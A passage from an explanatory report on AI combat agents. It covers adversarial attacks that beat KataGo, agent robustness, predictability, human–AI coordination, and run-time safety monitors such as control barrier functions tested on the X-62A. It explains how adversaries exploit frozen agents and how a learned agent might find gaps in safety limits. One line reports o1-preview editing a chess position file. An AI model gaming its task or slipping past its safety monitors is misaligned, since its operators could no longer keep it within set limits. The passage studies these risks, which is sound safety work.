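| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks in the table used some form of the ring. Another adversary found an unrelated flaw in the December 2023 network, which gave up two stones for no good reason. That attack won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well when it searched more.

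The defences did make attacks harder. An adversary trained from an early starting point against the nine-round KataGo won 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096 after further training. Defending also required a lot of computing, because finding the attacks for the nine rounds took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

KataGo's developer wrote in a discussion of *Go has been un-solved* that self-play missed the flaw because rings of this kind were too rare for the network to learn a general method for judging them. Before the special practice games, they appeared in far less than a few tenths of a percent of games. The repairs did not generalise because the number of variants is combinatorially large, the developer added in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings differ in size and in what they enclose, for example. A person who understands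 why one ring is in danger can recognise the others, but the network learned to handle the variants it had practised and remained vulnerable to new ones.

### Unfamiliar opponents in the air

Research on drones and simulated fighters has found similar weaknesses, though most of it tests agents against unfamiliar opponents rather than adversaries trained to beat them. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) describes an agent that trained against one rule-based opponent and then met eight variants of it. The agent did well overall but much worse against some variants. The biggest factor was whether the opponent had a rule to keep it from flying too low. The agent had apparently learned to exploit that rule, which is useless against an opponent without it.

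Self-play can still produce such narrow learning. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained an interceptor drone carrying a net against a drone trying to escape it. Over several cycles, one drone found a new strategy and the other learned to counter it. The trained interceptor was good at catching agile targets like its training partner but did worse against simpler ones, especially a hovering drone.

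Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, attribute such problems to training against only the newest opponent, because the agent adapts to that opponent and forgets how to beat older ones. They instead train against a pool of earlier opponents, much like the one APL used for its practice agents. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) reports real flights by a pursuer trained against such a pool. In five attempts against each evader, it caught a hovering drone and a circling drone every time, and a drone that steered away from it four times. Fifteen flights is a small sample, and none of the three evaders had trained to exploit the pursuer.

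A much harder test gives an attacker unlimited practice against the frozen agent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran this test in a two-player game. Agents trained against a varied population were mostly harder to exploit than an agent without such training, but the attacker eventually won more than half its games against every one of them.

Jiang (2026), in *UC-PSRO*, looked for the same benefit in a simulated swarm of 25 drones attacking a defended target. PSRO, short for policy-space response oracles, builds up a population of agents on each side by repeatedly training a new agent against a mixture of the other side's agents. Within Jiang's small training budget, PSRO did not reliably reduce exploitability. This result is hard to interpret because the full system completed at most 1 percent of its missions, which left little success for an adversary to take away. A simple hand-written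 controller completed all of the missions.

### How an enemy could find the flaw

An enemy air force would have a harder task than the researchers who attacked KataGo. The researchers could run the program as often as they liked and lose without consequence. An enemy pilot has no such access to the software in an American fighter, and may die the first time a tactic fails. Banger had only five bouts to look for a flaw in Heron's agent, and he found none he could exploit.

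Air combat also gives an attacker less room for odd behaviour. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries did best when they could lie on the floor without losing. In a sumo match, where falling means defeat, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, which worked very well against one opponent but less well than ordinary wrestling against two others. Adversaries were also less successful in a version with four-legged robots, whose bodies offered fewer joint positions to manipulate. A dogfighting agent sees its opponent as a single aircraft with a position, speed and attitude, and an aircraft that flies strangely to confuse it may get shot down.

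These obstacles are smaller for an enemy who has captured a working aircraft or stolen its software, and can run the agent in a simulator for as long as necessary. An enemy without the software could build a similar agent, look for flaws in it and try them on the real one. The low transfer rates in Go suggest that this would often fail at first, but Pelrine's success suggests that people could adapt the idea. He worked out how to use the trick by studying recorded games, and an air force can also record its fights.

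Nobody yet knows how much access an attacker needs in practice. DARPA's *SABER* programme aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems in realistic conditions, because such attacks have not been demonstrated in operational settings. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), organisers will give the attackers different amounts of information about each system to see how much difference it makes. There are no results yet, and the Go experiments show only that a superhuman agent can be badly exploitable, not how easily an enemy could exploit one in the air.

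### One flaw in every aircraft

The number of attempts matters more when every aircraft runs the same software, because a flaw discovered in one helps the enemy against all of them. If human pilots have different weaknesses, a discovery might help only against the pilot who revealed it. Suppose each fight gives the enemy a 1 percent chance of discovering a usable flaw in the software. After 100 fights, the chance of at least one discovery is 63 percent.

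A shared flaw also makes very large losses more likely, even when average losses stay the same. Imagine a force of 100 aircraft, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being lost. It will lose about ten, and the chance of losing more than 20 is less than one in a thousand. Now suppose the aircraft share a flaw but are otherwise safe. The enemy has a 10 percent chance of knowing the flaw, and if it does, it can destroy them all. The expected loss is still ten aircraft, but the chance of losing the entire force is now 10 percent.

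Shared policies are already common in research. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all the simulated F-16s use the same flying policies and the same command policy. Sun and Tan transferred one policy from the F-16 to four other types of aircraft, and a flaw in its tactics could transfer with it. Sharing also reduces the training needed, and identical networks helped OpenAI's Dota 2 agent coordinate its five heroes. If a shared policy has a flaw, one corrected version can repair the whole fleet.

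An air force that buys agents from several companies to reduce the risk may still get agents that share a flaw. The ring trick worked against Go programs from several developers and against the vision transformer. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, which all these programs used. Two contractors who train agents by self-play in similar simulators might also produce agents with the same flaw. To find out, an air force would have to train an adversary against one agent and test it on the other.

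### Pilots have habits too

Human tactics can also be exploited, as Banger's habit of avoiding head-on gun attacks showed. The training rules behind that habit applied throughout the Air Force, so human pilots can share a weakness just as a fleet of drones can. Machines can also learn to look for such habits. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that uses an opponent's earlier hands to adjust its play and exploit mistakes, while remaining competitive against near-perfect players.

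A combat agent can be worth using even if its exploitability is above zero, as long as it does better than a pilot would against the opponents an enemy can produce. If the enemy needs six months to find a flaw, an agent like Champion could be the better choice until then.

People have an advantage because they can adapt after losing. Banger had changed his tactics by the fifth bout, though he still lost. KataGo kept losing to the same trick because a frozen policy does not learn from defeat. Tseng and colleagues tried to build a program that never loses to a blunder a human would avoid, but none of their defences achieved this. A squadron that has lost two aircraft in the same odd way will discuss it that evening, while a fleet of frozen agents needs engineers to notice the pattern and retrain them.

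### What varied opponents and retraining can repair

Training against varied opponents is the most common remedy, and it helps if those opponents attack in the ways an enemy will. Han, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting the Robustness of Tactical Maneuver Decision-Making in Unmanned Aerial Combat Vehicles*, trained a population of dogfighting agents and rewarded them for differing from one another. One main agent was exempt, so that it could concentrate on winning while the others gave it varied practice. They report that this made policies more robust than other training methods did.

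A more robust agent can do worse against some opponents. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) notes that an agent trained against a growing pool of opponents may win less often against a particular one even as its overall win rate rises. An air force that wants an agent more like Steady may have to accept a lower score in ordinary tests.

Retraining reliably repairs a known flaw, and repeated retraining may do more. *GPT-Red* (2026), which covers language models rather than combat agents, reports that training an attacker and defenders together steadily improved the defenders' results on separate tests. In Go, nine rounds of retraining made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the ring weakness.

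Flaws therefore need to be repaired quickly, which conflicts with the normal way of making machines safe. Gleave and colleagues point out that engineers usually test a safety-critical system and then freeze it, so that later training can't introduce new faults. The Lockheed Martin team could send a corrected agent to the X-62A within hours, but a safety pilot was on board to take over if the correction went wrong. An uncrewed fleet would have no such pilot. Its commanders would have to choose between flying with a flaw the enemy knows and flying with a new policy that engineers have barely tested.

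## Predictable to whom, and in what respect

To choose between an old policy with a known flaw and a new one that engineers have barely tested, commanders need some idea of how each will behave. If an agent is unpredictable, an enemy will find it harder to fight, but a pilot flying beside it may collide with it.

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2020) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate a system's outputs or effects. Technical predictability is whether the system performs as accurately and consistently as it did in testing. Operational predictability is how well someone can anticipate the system's individual actions in the field, which depends on the task, the surroundings and the number of other systems involved. Understandability is a separate property, and means that a person can grasp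 why the system acts as it does. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, so its effects were predictable without being well understood.

The commander responsible for a combat agent, the pilot flying alongside it and the enemy might each try to predict its next move, the outcome of the fight, or what the agent will never do.

| | Next move | Outcome | Limits of behaviour |
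|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Rarely needs it | Needs it to decide whether to send the aircraft | Needs it to know who could be harmed |
| Pilot alongside | Needs it at close range | Finds it useful | Needs it to stay safe |
| Enemy | Would exploit it | May be deterred by it | Would exploit it in battle |

Some existing weapons are already predictable in some of these respects but not others. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Its operator may know what kind of target it will attack but not exactly when or where. An enemy can also exploit a known limit on a system's behavior, as the dogfighting agent did when it learned to take advantage of its opponent's rule against flying too low.

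### Sure of the win, unsure of the move

Programmers can be confident that their chess engine will win without knowing which moves it will make. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. The programmers of a superhuman engine therefore can't foresee its exact moves without a computer's help, but they can be more confident that it will win as it gets stronger.

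A spectator can be unsure of an engine's next move and still be confident about the result. Suppose a position offers 20 legal moves and the spectator, with no idea which the engine will choose, gives each a 5 percent chance. The spectator would make the same forecast for a player who picks moves at random, but would expect that player to lose. The spectator expects the engine to win because it picks moves that help it win.

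People can predict an agent's general behaviour without predicting its exact actions, but only if they know what it is trying to achieve. As Scharre explains, AlphaGo plays cautiously once it is ahead because it maximises its chance of winning, not its margin of victory. A spectator who expected it to seek the largest margin would mistake its safe moves for weak ones. Similarly, someone who had studied the AlphaDogfight damage formula could have guessed that a well-trained agent would attack at short range, but not how it would fly.

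Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable in some domain if a person can't hold all its possible strategies in mind. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't knock the board over. The novice can be sure of this without recognising the program's style, because the program can only output legal moves. o1-preview was not limited in this way, because it could edit the file that stored the position.

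Unlike a chess engine's moves, a fighter's actions have effects outside the contest. Shells that miss still land somewhere, and manoeuvres can carry the aircraft over a border or into the path of an airliner. A high win rate in dogfights is not evidence about these effects unless the tests measured them.

### The safety argument

The campaign group Article 36 argues that people need a sufficient understanding of a weapon to keep meaningful control of it, because without understanding they lose predictability. Applied to learned tactics, this concern becomes an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

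1. Commanders use a weapon responsibly only if they can foresee its effects.
2. A tactic outside human experience weakens that foresight.
3. Commanders should therefore not use such a tactic without stronger assurance than they would want for a familiar one.

The first premise is hard to reject, and the law imposes its own duties of foresight. But the premise concerns effects. A commander needs to predict a weapon's limits and outcomes: what it could hit, over what area and for how long, and how often it is likely to fail. Nobody expects the commander to know which way a human pilot will turn or what path a homing missile will follow.

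The second premise holds for some tactics more than others. The evasive turn that surprised the crew of the X-62A took an unusual path, but it was still a turn away from a missile and posed no obvious new danger to people on the ground. But an agent that had learned to attack radar sites by first destroying the power station next door would have changed who suffers from the attack.

Experience also teaches pilots what can go wrong. They know that a head-on gun attack can end in a collision, and they have rules and habits to prevent it. Nobody has that experience with a new tactic, so engineers have to find its dangers by testing, which is slow. If a tactic causes no accidents in n independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that its accident rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean trials rule out a rate above about 3 percent, and it takes about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1 percent.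 A flight test programme can't run nearly that many. A simulator can run them in a day, but its errors would affect all of them.

Even many trials are reassuring only if future fights resemble them. KataGo's record would have persuaded almost anyone to bet on it against an amateur, yet the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat it almost every time. Many Go players knew the style of such programs well by then, but that didn't protect KataGo from the ring attack. Whether a way of fighting is familiar or strange therefore doesn't settle whether it is safe.

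The conclusion holds in a narrower form. Commanders have good reason to want more assurance when a tactic could change what the weapon hits, or when it has rarely been tried in conditions like those of the coming fight. A tactic's strangeness is a good reason to check both, but a stranger tactic isn't necessarily more dangerous.

### Trusting results without an explanation

Some officers think that commanders will have to act on machine advice they can't understand. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) discuss AI systems that propose plans, not weapon systems that carry them out. They compare such plans to Ulysses Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in 1863. Grant left his supply lines behind and marched between two enemy armies, which his subordinate William Sherman thought reckless. Sherman obeyed because he knew and trusted Grant, who went on to capture Vicksburg.

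Hill and Blair argue that the more creative a machine's plan is, the harder people will find it to understand. Demanding an explanation may make matters worse, because the machine can produce a plausible one that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Hill and Blair instead propose adapting a check used in artillery, where a gun fires only after independent calculations of its aim agree. Several separately developed AI systems would study the same problem. If their answers agreed, the plan would go to the commander. If not, people would investigate why.

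How much it helps to consult several systems depends on whether they make independent mistakes. Suppose each of three systems endorses a disastrous plan 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will endorse it once in a thousand cases. If they share a flaw, all three may endorse it as often as once in ten, and their agreement will make commanders more confident in it. The ring attack on Go programs showed that separately developed systems can share a flaw.

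Artillery calculations also have one right answer, which tactical problems often don't. One good agent might break left to avoid an attack while another breaks right, and either turn could work. Requiring agents to agree would reject both turns, and might also reject an original plan that only the best system had found. Vicksburg is a weak precedent as well, since people remember Grant's plan because it succeeded. Sherman's objections would have been sound for many other marches without supplies.

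### Surprising only the enemy

Defenders of learned tactics can accept much of the safety argument and still want to surprise the enemy. An agent's own side has its reward function, test results and software, which the enemy lacks at first. That side can therefore have a good understanding of a tactic that baffles the enemy in the air.

Scharre calls unpredictability a key advantage in poker, where it can work even without secrecy. The same can be true in air combat. Suppose an agent can break left or right after two aircraft pass each other, and that it wins 30 percent of fights when the enemy guesses its direction and 70 percent when the enemy guesses wrong. If it always breaks left, an enemy who has noticed will hold it to 30 percent. If it breaks left four times out of five, the enemy will guess left and the agent will win 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38 percent. If it chooses each direction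 half the time, it wins 50 percent whatever the enemy guesses.

In that last case, neither the commander nor an enemy who has stolen the software can predict the next turn, as long as the random choice itself stays hidden. But the commander knows the win rate and that the aircraft will do one of two things. This kind of surprise also lasts, whereas a tactic that surprises only because it is new loses that advantage as the enemy learns to expect it.

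Commanders can therefore have the predictability they need without giving it to the enemy. It is harder for the agent to be predictable to a pilot flying alongside it and unpredictable to the enemy, because both want to know its next move. Suppose the pilot is flying level with the agent, 1,000 feet to its right, and both are doing 400 knots. If the agent breaks right at 9 g, it reaches the pilot's line of flight in less than three seconds. It could announce each turn over a data link, but the enemy might jam the link. The two aircraft could also fly farther apart, but they would then support each other less closely. Being unpredictable to an enemy also carries a risk in a crisis, when another government may misread what the aircraft is doing.

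### Partners who trained with their own copies

Self-play suits duels better than cooperation. In a duel, an agent close to a Nash equilibrium wouldn't need to know how people play, because no opponent could exploit it by much. Cooperation has no such guarantee, because there may be several good solutions that are incompatible with each other. For example, two copies of a driving agent could learn to keep left and never crash, but the same agent would be dangerous in a country where everyone keeps right.

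Researchers study this problem with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to tell one another about the colours and numbers of their cards, and try to play the cards of each colour in order. A perfect score is 25, and under the usual research rules three wrong plays reduce the score to zero. Agents that train together can turn hints into a private code, in which "this card is red" might mean "throw away your oldest card". They don't score higher for using a code that others would understand.

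*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) tested agents with partners from separate training runs, and these teams scored only slightly above zero. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best methods average up to 24.61 points when their agents play with their usual partners, so the problem wasn't a lack of skill.

Dizdarević and colleagues then measured how well different agents cooperate with human-like partners. To build these partners, they trained networks to imitate players from an online Hanabi community, then improved them by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from human play. The table gives average scores in the two-player game.

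| Training method | Human games used | Score with human-like partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 10.2 |
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.0 |
| Practice with an imitation of human players | 1,858 | 19.4 |
| Practice with a better imitation | 101,096 | 22.6 |
| Human-like agents paired with each other | 101,096 | 22.8 |

Off-Belief Learning does well without human data because it discourages private codes. At the first level, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been chosen at random, so a hint means little more than its literal content. At later levels, it interprets them as if an agent from the level below had made them, which lets conventions develop from a common starting point. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes a different approach, in which an agent learned by self-play but received the game as text. It cooperated with unfamiliar agents, including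 some trained with other algorithms, so self-play alone doesn't always prevent such cooperation. But neither result comes from play with real people, and the human-like partners imitate a community that shares a set of conventions.

People rely heavily on such conventions. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) compares how often the cards Hanabi players played failed with how often they would be expected to fail if players knew only the literal content of hints and the cards in view. For example, if that information leaves eight equally likely possibilities for a card and only three can be played, the predicted failure rate is 62.5 percent. The convention gap is the predicted failure rate minus the actual one.

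In human pairs the gap was 26.2 percentage points, so players were inferring a lot from their partners' choices that the hints didn't literally state. In pairs of simple rule-based agents it was −0.6 points. When people played with three different AI partners, literal information predicted similar failure rates with each, from 38 to 41 percent. But their plays failed 14.4 percent of the time with one partner that chose hints by reasoning about intentions, and 34.4 percent of the time with the partner that didn't. Two participants made more than half of the human plays, although the contrast also appeared when the same people played with different partners.

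Pilots, like Hanabi players, infer a partner's intentions from its actions. If a human wingman banks towards one of two enemy aircraft, the pilot may take it as a sign to attack the other. A self-trained agent might make the same turn for a reason the pilot would not guess. The Hanabi evidence suggests that such misunderstandings could be common between skilled partners. Unlike Hanabi players, however, pilots can talk and agree on a plan before take-off.

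### Teaching an agent to play with people

Diplomacy raises the same difficulty with more players. Seven countries compete for Europe, and nobody gets far without others' support or restraint, so an agent has to know how people respond. Scharre writes that agents for such games must train on human data. Diplodocus, the Meta agent that once abandoned all of England, combined self-play with a penalty for departing from human moves. Dizdarević and colleagues used the same kind of training for their human-like Hanabi partners:

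training loss = (1 − λ) × loss from reinforcement learning + λ × departure from human play

Training minimizes this loss. The number λ ranges from 0, where the agent ignores human habits, to 1, where it only imitates them. In between, the agent departs from human play when the gain is large enough. When Dizdarević and colleagues started from an imitation of human players but removed the penalty, the resulting agents were weak, incompatible with people, or both.

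The same penalty would discourage many of the tactics that make combat agents interesting. If pilots never attack head-on in the training data, an agent with a high λ will rarely do so. But Diplodocus's gamble with England shows that training with human data does not necessarily remove every unfamiliar strategy. An air force could also apply the penalty selectively, for instance when the agent is flying close to a friendly aircraft, and leave it free to fight in its own way elsewhere. It would then have to ensure that the agent could always tell the two situations apart.

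### Measuring pilots' trust

Predictability helps a teammate only if the teammate's expectations are accurate. Trust is well calibrated when a pilot relies on the agent in situations it can handle and takes over in those it can't. A pilot can trust the agent the right amount on average and still take over in the wrong fights. If the agent would lose 5 fights out of 100 and the pilot takes over in 5 chosen at random, the pilot has only a 5 percent chance of taking over in any particular fight the agent would lose.

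DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme included research on trust. Air Force test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. In January 2023 the Air Force Test Pilot School held a simulator event to gauge how closely pilots and agents were aligned, and it planned flights in the X-62A for later that year. DARPA's account describes these methods but gives no results.

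These measurements are ambiguous evidence of trust. A pilot's pulse may rise because the agent has done something alarming or because the aircraft is turning hard, and a calm pilot may trust the agent for good reason or may have stopped paying attention. Researchers could judge better whether pilots' trust matches the agent's reliability if they compared the sensor data with when pilots take over and whether the agent was about to fail, rather than relying on sensor data or takeovers alone.

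An agent's score is also a poor guide to how people feel about it. In a 2021 experiment that Fukushima and colleagues summarise, people preferred rule-based Hanabi partners to learned ones, even though teams with either kind scored similarly. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that an agent's scores with copies of itself and with other agents only weakly to moderately predicted whether people liked playing with it. A squadron that buys the agent with the best record in simulation could therefore find that its pilots prefer to fly with another.

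### Explaining an air-combat policy

Explanations might help pilots calibrate their trust. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood describes a growing field of research on explainable AI, which tries to make systems understandable to the people they affect. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent is explainable in a simple way by design, because engineers can always see which of its three policies the selector has chosen, so they know whether the agent is trying to get behind its opponent or lining up a shot.

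Pope and colleagues plotted these choices during fights, together with the angle between the agent's nose and its opponent. In one fight the agent started with the advantage, closed in and overshot after about 10 seconds. It then recovered, scored hits between about 22 and 26 seconds and won. The agent's mix of policies also differed markedly between fights against an opponent that moved at random and fights against a copy of the agent.

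A pilot who saw "aggressive shooter" on a display could expect a close attack and keep clear. The label would accurately show which policy was in control, unlike the invented explanations that Hill and Blair warn about. But it wouldn't show why the selector had chosen that policy, and it could change faster than anyone could read it. A good test of any such display would be whether pilots who see it predict the agent's next manoeuvre better than pilots who don't.

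### Identical agents, different results

Even engineers who have an agent's software may not be able to predict its behavior exactly by running a copy. When the Lockheed Martin team moved its agent to a computer with a different type of graphics processor, the chip that runs the neural network, the same fight could end differently, and sometimes a win became a loss or a loss became a win. Pope and colleagues gave identical networks identical inputs in identical software environments and found that the networks' outputs differed by about a millionth.

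They suspected that the chips rounded numbers differently, though they had not confirmed it. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. For example, suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number is lost in rounding and the total stays at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Each of the agent's three flying policies had a layer of 12,288 artificial neurons, so a single command required thousands of additions, which different chips may carry out in different orders.

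The agent sent commands 50 times a second, and each tiny difference slightly changed the aircraft's motion and therefore the next input. If the gap between two copies of a fight doubled every second, it would grow about a millionfold in 20 seconds. The selector could also magnify the gap suddenly, because when two policies scored almost equally, a difference of a millionth could decide which one took control.

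The engineers responded by retraining the policies with observations cut off after six decimal places and commands cut off after two. Two chips that produce 0.4312345 and 0.4312355 then both send 0.43. This removes the difference unless the two numbers differ in their first two decimal places, as 0.4299995 and 0.4300005 do. If commands are spread evenly, numbers a millionth apart will differ this way about once in 10,000 times. The agent sent four commands at each step, or 200 a second, so a mismatch would occur about every 50 seconds. Most fights that ended within 10 seconds would be identical on both chips, but a full 300-second bout would almost certainly diverge.

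Truncation should therefore make short fights much easier to reproduce, but it doesn't guarantee that long ones will match. Pope and colleagues don't report how often the two chips agreed after the change, but it doesn't seem to have made the agent weaker. The version they entered in the contest used truncated values throughout and won 134 more fights than it lost in 300 test bouts, compared with 111 more for an earlier version without truncation. The two versions also differed in training, so truncation may not have caused the improvement.

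In a real aircraft, sensor errors are far larger than a millionth and would outweigh the difference between chips. The finding matters more for testing and accident investigations. An agent's overall win rate may be the same on both chips even if individual fights end differently, so a commander could still rely on the average. But an investigator who replayed a fatal flight on another computer might see the agent act differently. To let investigators reconstruct what happened, the aircraft would have to record the agent's commands as well as the data it received.

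## Keeping a learned tactic within limits

Engineers can't make a combat agent's next move easy to predict without giving up some of its advantage, but they can try to limit what it does. If an aircraft manoeuvres freely above 5,000 feet and never goes lower, nobody has to predict its turns to know that it won't hit the ground. Defenders of learned tactics can therefore argue that fixed limits remove the danger and preserve the advantage. This works only if engineers can define the dangerous behaviour as a limit, the limit holds in flight, and the winning tactic doesn't depend on breaking it.

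### Penalties, human habits and overrides

The simplest method is to subtract points in training whenever the agent breaks a limit. A small penalty leaves a risky manoeuvre worthwhile if it wins often enough, as with the head-on shot, while a large one can make the agent too cautious to compete. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this balance as hard to tune, and notes that an agent that stays within its limits against its training opponents may break them against a new one.

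Engineers can also train the agent to stay close to human play, as Meta did with Diplodocus. Suppose pilots take a head-on shot once in 1,000 opportunities, and taking it would raise the agent's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. In a common version of this training, the best policy multiplies the human odds of taking the shot by e^(0.2/c), where c is the weight on staying close to human play. The agent takes the shot less than 1 percent of the time if c is 0.1, but 96 percent of the time if c is 0.02. A large weight suppresses unusual tactics whether or not they are dangerous, and a small one hardly restrains a tactic that wins. Copying people doesn't guarantee safety either, because pilots sometimes make mistakes such as flying into the ground.

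Run-time assurance uses a separate monitor that watches the aircraft in flight and overrides the controller when it is about to break a stated limit. Some monitors switch to a prepared escape manoeuvre, while others, called safety filters, adjust the controller's command just enough to keep the aircraft safe. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, which is much simpler than a neural network. That simplicity matters because testing an autonomous controller by traditional methods could take hundreds of billions of hours, according to Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, a safety analysis of a proposed flight test.

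### How a control barrier function works

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a formula h(x) that turns the aircraft's state x (its position, speed, attitude and so on) into a safety margin. The safe set is every state in which

h(x) ≥ 0

For an altitude floor, h can simply be the aircraft's height above the floor. The filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. When the agent's command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter sends the closest command that does. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) calculate this command by minimising the squared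 difference between the flight controller's command and the one the aircraft carries out.

Suppose the floor is at 10,000 feet, α is 0.1 per second, and the agent keeps ordering a descent of 400 feet per second.

| Altitude (feet) | Margin h (feet) | Fastest descent allowed (feet per second) | Descent the filter orders (feet per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 400 |
| 14,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 400 |
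| 12,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 11,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter first acts at 14,000 feet, ten seconds before the aircraft would otherwise reach the floor. Ten seconds later, the aircraft is still about 1,470 feet above the floor, and thirty seconds after the filter first acts, it is 200 feet above.

A larger α gives the agent more freedom but requires a harder pull-out. With α at 0.5, the filter wouldn't act until the aircraft was 800 feet above the floor, and the aircraft would then have to accelerate upward at 6.2 g. With α at 1, the filter wouldn't act until 400 feet, and the aircraft would need 12.4 g, which is more than any F-16 can achieve.

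The example also assumes that the agent can set its rate of descent directly. A real agent pulls the nose up or down, which changes the rate of descent only gradually. Engineers can deal with this by defining a second margin,

h₂ = dh/dt + αh

and applying the same condition to it. Suppose the aircraft is 3,000 feet above the floor and descending at 250 feet per second. Then h₂ is −250 + 300 = 50, and the condition works out to an upward acceleration of at least 20 feet per second squared, or about 0.6 g. If the agent is already pulling harder than that, the filter leaves it alone.

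The guarantee depends on how accurately the model represents the aircraft. The formulas in Molnar and colleagues' filter do not limit the size of its commands. The researchers tuned the filter to keep commands within reasonable bounds in simulation, and they note that simply cutting off excessive commands would void the formal guarantee.

### Pilots pushing against the limits

Guardrails, the system that *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes, avoids demanding impossible manoeuvres by planning around an escape that the aircraft can fly. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn now, and takes h to be the smallest margin along that path. It then blends the pilot's command with the one for the turn:

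command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, with λ = e^(−βh)

The number β sets how close to the limit the aircraft gets before Guardrails noticeably changes the pilot's commands. λ rises from almost 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has control, to 1 at the limit, where the escape turn takes over. When λ is 0.5, a pilot's command to roll left at 40 degrees per second and an escape command to roll right at 20 combine into a left roll at 10. Blending the commands this way takes much less computing than finding the smallest change that would keep the aircraft safe, but it changes the pilot's command by more than that minimum.

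The developers and the Air Force Test Pilot School tried Guardrails on the X-62A in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. They completed all 14 planned test points. The pilot's job was to try to break the limits:

- **Load:** The pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand far more than the permitted 4 g. The aircraft went over the limit by fractions of a g, because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed.
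- **Altitude:** The pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700. The aircraft stayed between them but bobbed gently up and down near the limits as control passed back and forth.
- **Geographic area:** The aircraft flew straight at a geofence, an invisible boundary on the map. Guardrails turned it parallel to the boundary, then kept it there while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the other side.

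Later tests combined the geofence with the altitude floor, and then with both the floor and the load limits. In one test, the pilot turned hard towards the geofence a second time while descending to the floor. The guardrails let the aircraft pull up but held the commanded load to 4 g. In another test, which lasted ten minutes, the pilot tried several times to break the limits. The aircraft never crossed the geofence or went below the floor.

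A pilot trying to break a limit tests it better than one flying normally, but this pilot had only a few flights to look for a gap. A learned agent could find one, as the adversaries in Go did, if it had billions of practice steps and could earn more reward beyond the limit. No learned agent flew in these tests. The flying was also much gentler than a dogfight at 9 g, and Guardrails began to act well above the altitude floor, which would deny a fighter airspace it might need. Its developers left separation from other aircraft for future work.

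### Safety trips and HAVE HOLIDAYS

The X-62A had a form of run-time assurance long before it carried AI agents. Its "safety trips", which engineers proved in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. Hobbs and colleagues say such a system may track variables such as airspeed, g-forces, roll rate, the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, and how far and how fast the control surfaces move. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot.

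Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot in DARPA's dogfighting programme. He told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially", but then slowly improve. He considered all the AI flights low-risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. In *The AI Test Force*, Prince quotes James Valpiani as similarly saying that the X-62A can carry immature software without ever really endangering the aircraft or its crew.

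Safety trips make it possible to test strange tactics in the air, but an uncrewed fighter has no safety pilot to take over. A trip also ends the agent's part in the fight, which is acceptable in a test but could be fatal in combat. A filter keeps the agent flying, so it suits a combat aircraft better if it is reliable enough.

The Test Pilot School tried newer limits in April 2026, in a project called HAVE HOLIDAYS that ran alongside the HAVE HEAT intercepts. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an official Air Force account, Kohler reports that the project tested "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits their users set. The school also installed an agent from an outside supplier on the X-62A. Kohler doesn't say what the rules were, whether that agent flew under them or how well they worked.

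### Training inside the filter

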